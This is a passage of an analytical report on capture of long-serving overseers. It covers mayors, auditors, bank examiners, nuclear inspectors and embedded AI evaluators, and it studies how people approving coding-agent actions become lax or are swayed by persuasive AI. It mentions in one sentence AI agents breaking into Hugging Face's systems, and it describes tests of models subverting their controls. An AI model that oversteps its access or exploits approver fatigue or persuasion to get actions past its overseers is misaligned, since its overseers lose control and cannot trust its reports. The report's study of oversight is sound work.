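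One more term for the same mayor reduced the number of bidders by about 11% and the winning discount by about 6%. Local firms won 5% more often, and the largest share of contracts won by a single firm rose by about a quarter. Although the pattern was clear, the harm was modest. The average €540,000 project cost roughly €3,400 more, which is well under 1% of its price.

A second test used Italy's two-term limit, introduced in March 1993. Terms that began before it did not count, so mayors first elected just before the reform could serve one more term than those elected just after. The extra term again reduced the number of bidders, by 17%, and the discount, by 10%. The effect on local firms was too uncertain to count as a finding in this test.

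Coviello and Gagliarducci found two reasons to doubt that experienced mayors pay more because they have learned which firms do good work. Projects finished about a month later for each extra term the mayor had served, so towns were not getting more punctual work for the higher price. Towns with long-serving mayors also paid more for goods and services, whose quality varies less than that of a road or a school. Coviello and Gagliarducci think collusion with a few local firms is the best explanation, but they have no direct evidence that any mayor misbehaved.

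The results don't show whether the capture rate rises with tenure, as in the rising-rate model. Even at a constant rate, a mayor in his third term is more likely to have been captured than one in his first, because there has been more time for it to happen. Coviello and Gagliarducci looked for a nonlinear effect of additional years and found none. In their own model, the mayor meets a contractor at random each term until he finds one willing to pay, so the capture rate is close to constant. If the rate is constant, rotation would mainly shorten the corrupt relationship.

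The official who ran the auctions also became more entrenched. With each additional term, the largest share of auctions run by a single official rose by about a fifth, from an average of 60%. Some of the harm may therefore come from the official's long service rather than the mayor's. For the same reason, a bank that rotates its approver but leaves the manager above her and the clerk beside her in place could miss part of the problem.

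Mayors who could not stand again attracted about 10% more bidders than those who could, and local firms won less often. Of these mayors, 46% later won another elected post in the same town, so even in their last term many had a career and reputation to protect, like the loan officers who were about to hand over their borrowers. This comparison did not use close elections, and the pattern reversed in small towns, so this evidence is weaker than the main result.

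### The fraud examiners' survey

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) asks its members every two years to describe frauds they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The employer had job rotation or mandatory leave in 27% of cases. In those cases, the median loss was $65,000 and the median duration was 8 months, compared with $128,000 and 12 months in the others.

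These figures cover only frauds that somebody caught, so they are weaker evidence for rotation and leave than they look. They don't prove that the controls halve losses, though consultants could easily quote them that way. Suppose a bank without a leave rule catches three frauds, of $60,000, $128,000 and $300,000. The median is $128,000. The bank then introduces mandatory leave, which exposes two more frauds, of $20,000 and $65,000, that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The median falls to $65,000, although the three original frauds cost the same as before. Catching the two extra frauds is a real benefit, but it doesn't mean that losses have halved.

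Employers also choose their controls, and larger firms are more likely to have a leave rule because they can cover absences more easily. ACFE found that firms with fewer than 100 employees had the highest median loss of any size group. But size alone can't explain the result, because the medians for the size groups ranged only from $100,000 to $126,000, a much smaller difference than the one between firms with and without the control.

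Better management is a more serious alternative explanation. ACFE reports that losses and speed of detection were 44% to 55% better at firms that used surprise audits, management reviews or active monitoring of their data. If three such controls each halved the loss independently, a firm with all of them would lose an eighth as much as a firm with none. More probably, careful firms have several controls at once, and the figure for each one includes the effects of the others. Separating the effect of rotation or leave would require comparing firms whose other controls were similar.

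If frauds began at random times of year and one annual absence exposed every fraud still running, half would last no more than six months. The actual median was eight months, even though audits and tips also caught people. So either the absences missed many frauds or, as at Allfirst, firms did not fully enforce their rules.

Losses in the survey also rose with the fraudster's tenure. The median was $50,000 for people with less than a year at the employer, $100,000 for one to five years, $138,000 for six to ten and $200,000 for more than ten. Trust built up over the years may explain part of this, but tenure also limits how long a fraud can have lasted. Long-serving staff also tend to hold higher posts, and the median loss was $475,000 for owners and executives, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees. ACFE measured time with the employer, whereas rotation would change only time in the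 post. Someone with fifteen years' service may have held the relevant post for only one year.

### When colleagues stop meeting

Frauds by three or more people had a median loss of $324,000 in the ACFE survey, almost six times the median for people acting alone. It therefore matters whether people collude less when they spend less time together. The sudden move to remote work in 2020 gave researchers an unusual chance to study this, because the pandemic separated colleagues for reasons unrelated to fraud.

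Barrios, Guo and Zhu (2025), in *Fraud at a Distance?*, compared firms whose work was easy to do from home with firms whose work was not. After 2020, financial misconduct fell substantially in the firms better suited to remote work, on several measures of misreporting. It fell more where work depended heavily on teams. Barrios and colleagues conclude that misconduct is a team activity that depends on face-to-face meetings, shared norms and trust.

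The fall was also larger in firms with effective internal controls, which suggests that distance supplements those controls but is a poor replacement for them. However, the pandemic changed much else about these firms that year, and misreporting in published accounts is very different from an approver's relationship with one department.

In *Work-from-home and the risk of securities misconduct*, Cumming, Firth and colleagues (2023) studied individual London traders at a global investment bank. They counted the alerts that the bank's surveillance software raised when a trader appeared to break a rule. Working from home reduced a trader's chance of an alert by 14.7 percentage points a year. The bank did not choose at random whom to send home, and those it sent had fewer alerts even before the pandemic, so the researchers compared how much each group's alerts changed, not how many each group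 had.

The researchers had good reasons to expect the opposite, such as weaker supervision at home and unmonitored personal calls. These also make the result harder to interpret, because a trader who arranges something on his own phone may not set off an alert. Fewer tips exchanged in person and less exposure to colleagues' bad habits would also explain the fall. Together with the findings of Barrios and colleagues, these explanations make it fairly plausible that separation reduces collusion.

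Both studies concern colleagues who lost in-person contact but could still write to each other. They therefore provide little evidence about influence through written messages, which is how an AI system would usually reach its approver.

### What it costs to move people

Rotation has drawbacks that limit how often a bank can move its approvers. In *Do Relationships Matter?*, Drexler and Schoar (2014) measured what happened to borrowers when their loan officer was away. They used records from 2006 to 2008 at BancoEstado, the largest lender to small businesses in Chile, with 187,000 clients and 480 officers. The loans had no effective collateral, so officers relied heavily on what they knew about each client.

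| Outcome for the client | Usual rate | Change when the officer was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Gets a new loan in a given month | 5.98% | down 1.18 percentage points |
| Misses a payment, if up to date | 4.04% | up 0.87 percentage points |
| Defaults, if already more than 60 days late | 33.26% | up 6.09 percentage points |

Clients applied for fewer loans, and stand-ins approved a smaller share of applications. A refusal could mean the stand-in lacked information about a sound borrower, or that he saw a weakness the regular officer had overlooked. Drexler and Schoar favour the first explanation for most absences. When an officer fell ill, for example, his clients became more likely to get a loan from another bank, which suggests they were creditworthy.

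Approvals fell most sharply after dismissed officers left, particularly for clients those officers had known for a long time. Drexler and Schoar think weak officers had been renewing loans to old clients to hide earlier bad decisions, and that their replacements stopped. In these cases the fall in lending was partly a benefit, because it resembles what a bank hopes a new approver will do.

The harm from an absence also depended on the handover. Officers who fell sick had no time to brief anyone, and new lending to their clients fell by about a fifth. Officers who resigned usually gave a few weeks' notice and had reason to protect their reputations with other banks. Their clients were late with payments more often, but defaulted no more often and got new loans about as easily as before. Officers going on maternity leave seem to have arranged loans for their clients in advance.

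A good briefing therefore makes a move less disruptive, but it can also pass on the outgoing approver's bias in favour of the department. A bank could limit this by having her hand over contracts, price lists and unresolved questions, and letting her successor form his own opinion of the department.

Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, also studied mandatory rotation of loan officers and found that it can harm performance when officers rely on impressions that nobody else can verify. Managers then cannot tell whether the old officer or the new one is to blame for a loan that goes wrong, so both can neglect it. Where there are documents to check, the fear of what a successor will find can work as it did in Argentina. Together, the two studies suggest that rotation is better suited to an approver who compares invoices with contracts than to one who relies on her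 feel for a department.

Norden, Van Doornik and Wang (2025), in *Labor Turnover, Information Production, and Bank Risk*, found that high staff turnover left banks with poorer information and higher risk, especially when they lost experienced loan officers. Planned rotation keeps those people in the organisation, so it should do less harm than losing them, and a two-week absence should do less still. Drexler and Schoar counted an officer as absent only in months when he worked less than two weeks, and the average sick leave lasted about two months, so their figures probably overstate the harm from ordinary mandatory leave.

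A bank may be able to get the benefits of personal contact without tying each client to one person. In *The Personal Side of Relationship Banking in India*, Schoar reports a randomised experiment with small-business borrowers at the country's largest commercial bank. Some received regular calls from one assigned manager, and others from a manager chosen at random from a small team each time. Both groups repaid much better than the comparison group and were happier with the service. The result suggests that a bank could draw each approver from a small, informed pool and keep some of the benefits of a long relationship, although the experiment measured the behaviour of borrowers, not approvers.

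## Auditors, resident inspectors and evaluators inside AI companies

External auditors, bank examiners and the inspectors who work inside nuclear plants are the closest parallel to people who oversee one AI system for a long time. They spend nearly all their time judging other people's proposals, often for years at the same organisation, whereas loan officers and mayors do this as one part of a larger job. Auditors, examiners and inspectors have argued for decades about how long one person should stay with the same organisation.

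### The familiarity threat

A company pays an accounting firm to check its accounts, and investors rely on the firm's opinion. The audit partner, the senior accountant who leads the work, is in much the same position as the approver at the bank.

The *International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* lists five threats to an auditor's objectivity: self-interest, having to review her own earlier work, promoting the client's case, intimidation, and familiarity. Familiarity is the danger that a long or close relationship with a client will make her "too sympathetic to their interests or too accepting of their work". An approver can be captured in this way without taking a bribe or noticing any change in herself. The threats often occur together. For example, if an auditor finds an error in her sixth year with a client that she missed in her second, reporting it exposes her as well as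 the client.

The code's section on long association says that an auditor can grow too familiar with a client's operations, its senior managers or the financial statements themselves. She can become too familiar with the statements even if she has no personal attachment to anyone at the client. For example, an odd method for valuing stock may seem normal to her after she has seen it for six years.

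According to the code, an auditor also needs to understand a company to audit it well, so the remedies include changing her role on the audit or having someone outside the team review her work, as well as replacing her.

### Limits on partners and limits on firms

After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, the US Congress limited how long the same partners could oversee a company's audits. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had served it since the 1980s and kept permanent offices in its headquarters. Section 203 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if the lead partner, or the partner who reviews the audit, has worked on the company's audits in each of the previous five years. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American securities markets, required these partners to wait five years before returning. Under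 the profession's earlier rule, a partner could stay for seven years and return after two.

Replacing the audit partner does not remove the firm's interest in keeping the client's fees, so the European Union limits how long both the partner and the firm can serve. Under Regulation 537/2014, which has applied since June 2016, a firm can normally audit a listed company, bank or insurer for no more than ten years. The outgoing firm must give its successor a handover file.

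| Rule | Who must leave | Longest term | Cooling-off period |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Lead and reviewing partners | 5 years | 5 years |
| United States | Other partners with a large role | 7 years | 2 years |
| International code | Lead partner | 7 years | 5 years |
| European Union | Main audit partners | 7 years | 3 years |
| European Union | The whole firm | 10 years; countries may allow 20 after a public tender, or 24 with joint auditors | 4 years |

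The international code also bars a lead partner, while she is away, from advising the audit team about the client or dealing frequently with the client's senior managers. The Federal Reserve's leave procedure similarly bars people on leave from relaying instructions, but for two weeks instead of five years.

The United States also considered limiting how long a firm could audit the same company. In August 2011 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of listed companies, published a *Concept Release on Auditor Independence and Audit Firm Rotation*. It reported that the 100 largest companies had kept the same auditor for 28 years on average. The board's main argument was financial, since a firm that expects to lose a client on a fixed date has less reason to please the client's managers. However, the board admitted that a preliminary look at its inspections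 showed no correlation between how long a firm had audited a company and how many faults inspectors found.

More than 600 people and organisations sent comments, and most opposed the idea. They objected to the expense and the loss of knowledge, and some pointed out that large companies have very few firms to choose from. A company that uses one of the four biggest firms for its audit and two others for consulting may have only one independent replacement. In July 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid the board from requiring firm rotation. The Senate never passed the bill, but the board dropped the project early the next year. In 2017 it adopted a much milder rule requiring auditors to state in their reports the year they began serving the client.

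### When a partner knows she must leave

Most studies of auditors use only the published accounts, so researchers have to guess what the auditor changed. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) uses data from China, where partners had to rotate after five years. The data include each company's profit before and after the audit. The difference is an audit adjustment, a correction that the auditor persuaded the company to make.

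Adjustments were more frequent in the departing partner's final year and in her successor's first. The rise in the successor's first year fits the idea that a new partner notices errors the previous one missed. The most likely explanation for the rise in the final year is that the departing partner wants to correct errors before someone else finds them. Argentina's loan officers did much the same when they downgraded weak borrowers shortly before a handover.

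An adjustment can also mean that the company's draft was unusually bad rather than that the auditor was stricter. This objection is weaker for the final-year result, because companies have no obvious reason to prepare worse drafts in the year before a new partner arrives.

American evidence is less favourable to rotation. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) studied a large number of listed companies, using data that the PCAOB collects for its inspections. On average, they found no decline in audit quality over a partner's term, and little sign of a benefit from a fresh look after a five-year rotation. Audit hours fell over a partner's term while fees rose. Since quality didn't fall too, the drop in hours more probably reflects partners learning to work faster than complacency.

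These results provide little evidence about partners who stay for ten or fifteen years, because the law had already ended such long tenures. They also come from a system in which every partner knew that a successor was coming. Quality would be steady for five years if the prospect of a successor kept partners careful throughout, but also if the rule were unnecessary. The American data can't easily separate these two explanations.

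Accounting firms also prepare for a rotation in ways that soften it. Dodgson, Agoglia and colleagues (2020), in *Managing the Auditor-Client Relationship through Partner Rotations*, interviewed experienced audit partners, who described a long process of choosing a successor and building her relationship with the client before she took over. The equivalent at the bank would be letting the head of buildings meet the candidates and say which one he preferred. Preparing this way protects the firm's business and spares the client some disruption, but the new partner may already know the client well when she takes over.

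### Italy's nine-year limit on firms

Italy began requiring listed companies to change their audit firm in 1975. A firm served a three-year term and could be renewed twice, for a maximum of nine years. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016) compared unusual accruals across the three terms. These are the parts of a company's profit that come from accounting estimates instead of cash and that its business doesn't readily explain. Auditors seemed to take a stricter view of these estimates in their third term, when they could no longer be renewed.

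*Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) examined the effects of changing audit firms in Italy. In its first year, a new firm worked about 17% more hours than usual for a fee about 16% lower, or roughly 28% less per hour, but it charged more in later years. The outgoing firm showed no sign of neglecting its final audit, for which it charged about 7% extra. The quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later.

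Both studies found that the early years were the weakest, but they suggest different remedies. If new auditors are lenient because they want a renewal, the remedy is one long term with no renewal. If they make mistakes because they don't yet know the company, the remedy is a better handover or fewer changes of auditor. The Italian data can't fully separate these explanations, because auditors in their third term both knew the client best and had no further renewal to seek.

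### Why partners and firms give different results

When a partner rotates off an audit, her firm keeps the files, most of the team and its knowledge of how the client works. Little is lost, because her successor can start with a good understanding of the company. But the change also brings less benefit, because the successor works for the same firm as the partner whose work she is checking, and that firm may have to pay if she reveals a serious old error.

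A new firm has no such reason to protect its predecessor, and may even enjoy finding a rival's mistakes. But it starts from the handover file and at first depends heavily on the client's explanations, as Kerviel's inexperienced manager depended on his. Gipper and colleagues found that changes of firm were more disruptive than scheduled changes of partner and more likely to affect quality. However, American companies choose when to change firms, and often do so when something is already wrong.

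The studies also measure different things. An audit adjustment shows that an auditor corrected an error, while unusual accruals are a much less direct sign of audit quality because a sound company can have them too. These differences make the studies too weak a basis for concluding that rotating people works and rotating firms does not. The findings are more consistent on two narrower points: auditors tend to be stricter when they expect someone else to inspect their work, and newly arrived auditors are more independent but know less about the company.

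### Inspectors with offices at the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. Most plants have at least two. They have offices on the site, can enter the control room unannounced, and usually live nearby. They see things a visiting inspector would miss, such as how the night shift behaves or how long a leaking valve has gone unrepaired. They also see the same plant staff every working day, and perhaps outside work too.

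The commission has limited an inspector's stay at one plant to seven years to preserve objectivity. It also bars its employees from owning shares in the companies it regulates. Specialists from its regional offices carry out particular inspections, so the commission never relies solely on the residents' view.

A resident inspector depends less on the plant than an auditor does on a client. The plant's owner pays fees to the commission but cannot choose the inspector, negotiate her salary or replace her with a more agreeable one. When her seven years end, the commission can give her another post. Because other rules already deal with money, the term limit only has to deal with familiarity. This arrangement is a good model in principle, though nobody has compared plants whose inspectors had long and short terms, as economists compared Italian mayors.

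In May 2025 an executive order directed the commission to revise its reactor oversight system and reduce "unnecessary burdens". If this leads to fewer inspections, each resident inspector's judgement and independence will matter more.

### Three weeks at the New York Fed

Bank examiners can quickly be captured by the banks they supervise. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors, some of whom worked inside the banks, had missed so much. Beim and McCurdy's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) found that examiners deferred too readily to the banks and were slow to press their findings. Many staff were afraid to speak up, and the search for consensus weakened what they wrote.

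One employee told the reviewers, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." A single remark from a confidential interview can't show how often capture happens. But it conflicts with the assumption behind term limits of five or seven years, which would come far too late for an examiner who becomes deferential in her first month.

The reviewers' account suggests why it could happen so quickly. Examiners relied on the banks for information and feared that a hostile bank would give them less. They also learned from their colleagues and managers how much criticism was acceptable, so a newcomer could adopt the office's deference before she had a friend at the bank. In such an office the managers influence every examiner, and rotating the examiners doesn't remove that influence.

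The New York Fed later hired examiners from outside, and one examiner's experience shows how hard it is for newcomers to get their findings accepted. Bernstein's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), published by ProPublica, describes the case of Carmen Segarra, who joined in late 2011 and was assigned to Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman lacked a proper firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She says that her superiors pressed her to change this finding, and the New York Fed fired her after seven months. It denied that her finding was the reason, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2014 without a trial. But her secret recordings of meetings show colleagues debating how softly to word their criticisms.

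American law is stricter about an examiner's next job. A senior examiner may not work for a bank she has overseen until a year after she leaves the regulator. This removes some of the temptation in De Chiara and Schwarz's model, in which a firm rewards lenient regulators with good jobs.

### Evaluators move into AI companies

In the autumn of 2026, the AI companies Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began to bring in outsiders. Both had long hired outside evaluators to test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, but mostly kept them at a distance. Pressure grew after OpenAI's AI agents, programs that act with little supervision, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

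On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with employee-like access. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Later that month, executives of six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

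These evaluators judge the company that built an AI system rather than approving the system's requests one by one. The company chooses them and decides what they can see. In that respect they resemble auditors more than nuclear inspectors. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic prefers to compare them with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect.

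Anthropic's first team with such access came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported in October that six METR employees had desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly. According to Clubic, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague. This should help the evaluators find problems, but it also creates the conditions in which auditors expect a familiarity threat.

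OpenAI followed on 16 November with much shorter visits from four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI testing whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review OpenAI's own tests. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will carry out two assessments, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor training.

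### Rules about access, and few about time

More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. They asked for independent evaluators, the involvement of several organisations with different views, openness about methods and findings, protection from retaliation, and the same level of access as senior staff. None of the five conditions sets a maximum term, requires rotation or mentions a cooling-off period. The letter says its list is incomplete, and the signatories were more concerned with getting evaluators into AI companies.

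OpenAI has gone a little further by including a heading for "Conflict disclosures & cool off periods" in the protocols it set out in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed an official register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report misconduct by auditors. Such a register could also record how long each auditor has worked for each company, as American audit reports already do for accounting firms.

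Companies have discussed whether to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The aim was to keep evaluators from carrying secrets to a rival, rather than to prevent capture. This may be sensible for security, but it would leave each evaluator with only one company as a reference point, whereas a nuclear inspector who moves to a second plant can see what the first did better.

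Familiarity is unlikely to be a serious problem in a six-week visit unless capture happens as fast as it did for the New York Fed's examiner. But the evaluators' organisations already have longer relationships with the AI companies. METR had worked on several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in the year before its team moved in, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and Apollo Research had already carried out joint research with OpenAI. As in auditing, the individuals may change while their employer still has an interest in staying.

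Short pilots can strengthen evaluators' interest in pleasing the company. An organisation that hopes OpenAI will invite it back is like an Italian audit firm in its first term, when the firm knows least about the client and has the most to gain from a renewal. A fixed term of two or three years, which the company could neither shorten nor renew, would reduce the pressure to please it and give evaluators time to learn how it works.

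### Money, jobs and evidence

Term limits cannot fix a conflict of interest that affects the whole organisation. On the day the open letter appeared, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the consultancy Accenture would also evaluate it. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture but says pooled or government funding would be better.

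Accenture was already Anthropic's business partner. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude (Anthropic, 2025). The open letter says that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they evaluate, and Accenture does not appear to meet that condition. Replacing the evaluators every year would not change this, because each new team would still work for Accenture.

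An evaluator may also want to work for the company one day. Bank examiners face a one-year ban on such moves for this reason. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside evaluations, because it covers only simultaneous employment, not jobs evaluators have just left or hope to get. Citing METR's disclosures, he says that one evaluator on its assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there, yet METR could still answer "No" to the standard's question about simultaneous employment. He doesn't show that this changed any finding, and METR's disclosure at least let readers judge for themselves.

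*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, a post by Bak-Coleman (2026), traces how staff and funding move between AI companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman is a committed critic, and a shared funder does not prove that anyone has softened a finding. But these ties matter to a company that relies on several evaluators to check one another, because shared donors, former colleagues and hopes of future access could weaken all of their checks at once.

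The company's control over evidence is another common cause. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. METR listed what it could and could not discuss, so readers know that evidence is missing, but they still have to take much of the argument on trust.

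Apollo's evaluators at OpenAI must tell the company before having a substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't approved in advance, and none of the evaluators can read the company's internal chat, according to Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI says evaluators may ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi notes that Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Société Générale's controllers similarly relied on the person they were checking when they took their questions about Kerviel's trades to Kerviel. A new evaluator with the same restrictions would still depend on OpenAI for information.

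Six people also cannot check everything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, says that large banks have whole teams of examiners and rotate them. His remark is an opinion from a neighbouring industry, but rotation does require qualified replacements, and few organisations can yet do this work. Opponents of audit-firm rotation also complained about a shortage of replacements, in a market with four large firms.

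Even a small field could use the part of rotation that worked on China's auditors and Argentina's loan officers, the expectation that a successor would check their work. A company could agree at the start that a second organisation will take over after a fixed term and read the first one's complete files, including the passages redacted from the public version. The first evaluators would then know that a competent successor would check their judgement against evidence that outsiders never see.

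## How people's oversight of AI systems changes with exposure

Few people work as embedded evaluators, but many programmers already approve an AI system's actions in their daily work. They use coding agents, which are AI programs that write and run code and may ask the same person for permission dozens of times a day. Whether rotation would help depends largely on whether people become more lenient over months with the same agent or as soon as they start using it.

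### What experienced users let through

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, users have to approve each action, but they can switch on full automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

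Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They stopped it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between an instruction and the agent's next stop.

The gradual rise in automatic approval is consistent with the model in which the risk of capture grows with tenure, but it may also mean that users have learned the agent is reliable. Suppose checking a small edit takes ten seconds, and one edit in 2,000 contains a mistake that takes an hour to repair. Checking all 2,000 would take more than five hours and save one hour of repairs, so skipping the checks is sensible. The same good record wouldn't justify skipping the check on an action that could delete a customer database.

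There is some evidence that this trust was justified. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks Anthropic's staff gave it doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

Users may also have become complacent. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, looks the same in a usage log as well-founded trust. Most of the agent's actions are harmless, so a user who stops checking them will usually see no bad result.

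Anthropic favours the explanation that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. The higher interruption rate fits this, but the reasons for the interruptions weaken it as evidence. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the five most common reasons was to stop a dangerous action, although some of the corrections may have done so. The rate is therefore better evidence of how people steer the agent than of whether they would catch a harmful request. The Decoder also played down the increase, reporting that experienced users gave the agent more freedom without intervening much more often.

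Part of the change may have little to do with users' judgement. New users start with manual approval because it is the default, and some would have switched it off on the first day if they had known how. The most experienced users were also an unusual group. Anthropic's figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time it published the study in February had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before they reached 750 sessions.

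Anthropic adds that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. A bank's approver can't test an invoice this way.

### One dangerous request

An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives some indication of how many harmful actions people approve, which usage figures don't show. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research firm for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect.

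Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests.

More than four in five testers therefore failed before they had spent long with the agent, so months of familiarity can't explain those failures. The further decline happened within a single session, which fits fatigue better than capture. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. But a tester might also learn from 50 harmless requests in a row that refusing is never necessary, which is closer to misplaced trust. Researchers could distinguish the two by sending the next dangerous request from a system the tester had never used. A tired person would miss that one too, whereas someone who had come to trust the first system might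 look at it properly.

The testers had less reason to be careful than a programmer at work, because the code wasn't theirs and nothing they cared about could break. If the switch wasn't timed at random, those who had already answered 50 requests may also have been faster and less careful from the start. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most of these requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people answer them badly.

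Real users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts work. The approval rate alone proves little, since most requests are presumably harmless. The rejection rate is more informative, because a captured approver would probably be lenient about plans too. Rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a different version, but the gap suggests that people still use their judgement when they can evaluate what the agent shows them, and answer small technical requests out of habit.

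### What one conversation can do

In these cases the agent only asked for permission. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that an AI system that tries to persuade people can have a large effect in a single conversation, based on four experiments with 6,923 people in total (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*).

In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in participants' ratings with the change among people who had chatted about a neutral topic.

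| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| AI systems | About 13 points |

The debaters chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. This is more worrying for a bank than the average shift, because an approver who moves from opposing a payment to supporting it will approve it.

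The effect extended to small sums of money. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to an AI system gave about 21 pence more on average, and those who talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

Knowledge of a topic may give an approver only limited protection against persuasion by an AI system. Among survey participants who knew more about the topic, the AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt lied to. An approver should be harder to persuade than these participants, because she has a duty to refuse and can read the contract.

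When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI systems write messages of human length at human speed, the systems lost their advantage and did no better than debaters who had been coached on their earlier conversations. So how much a system influences a person at first contact depends partly on how much it is allowed to write, which its deployer can control.

Most of the effect also wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants from the policy experiments rated the proposals again. In this group, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

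The simple models of capture assume that an approver, once captured, stays so until she leaves the post. That looks too pessimistic for someone who has only one conversation with the system. If the effect faded at a steady rate over ten months, half would be gone in less than four, though it may well have faded faster at first. This fading does not protect against a single large fraudulent payment, because the approver needs to be persuaded only on the day she signs. An approver who hears from the system every morning may never have time to recover. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

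### Four weeks with a chatbot

Two trials have followed people through a month of repeated conversations. They measured attachment and reliance, which could lead to capture, but no participant had to approve anything.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, compulsive use of the chatbot, and emotional dependence (feeling a need for the chatbot and distress without it).

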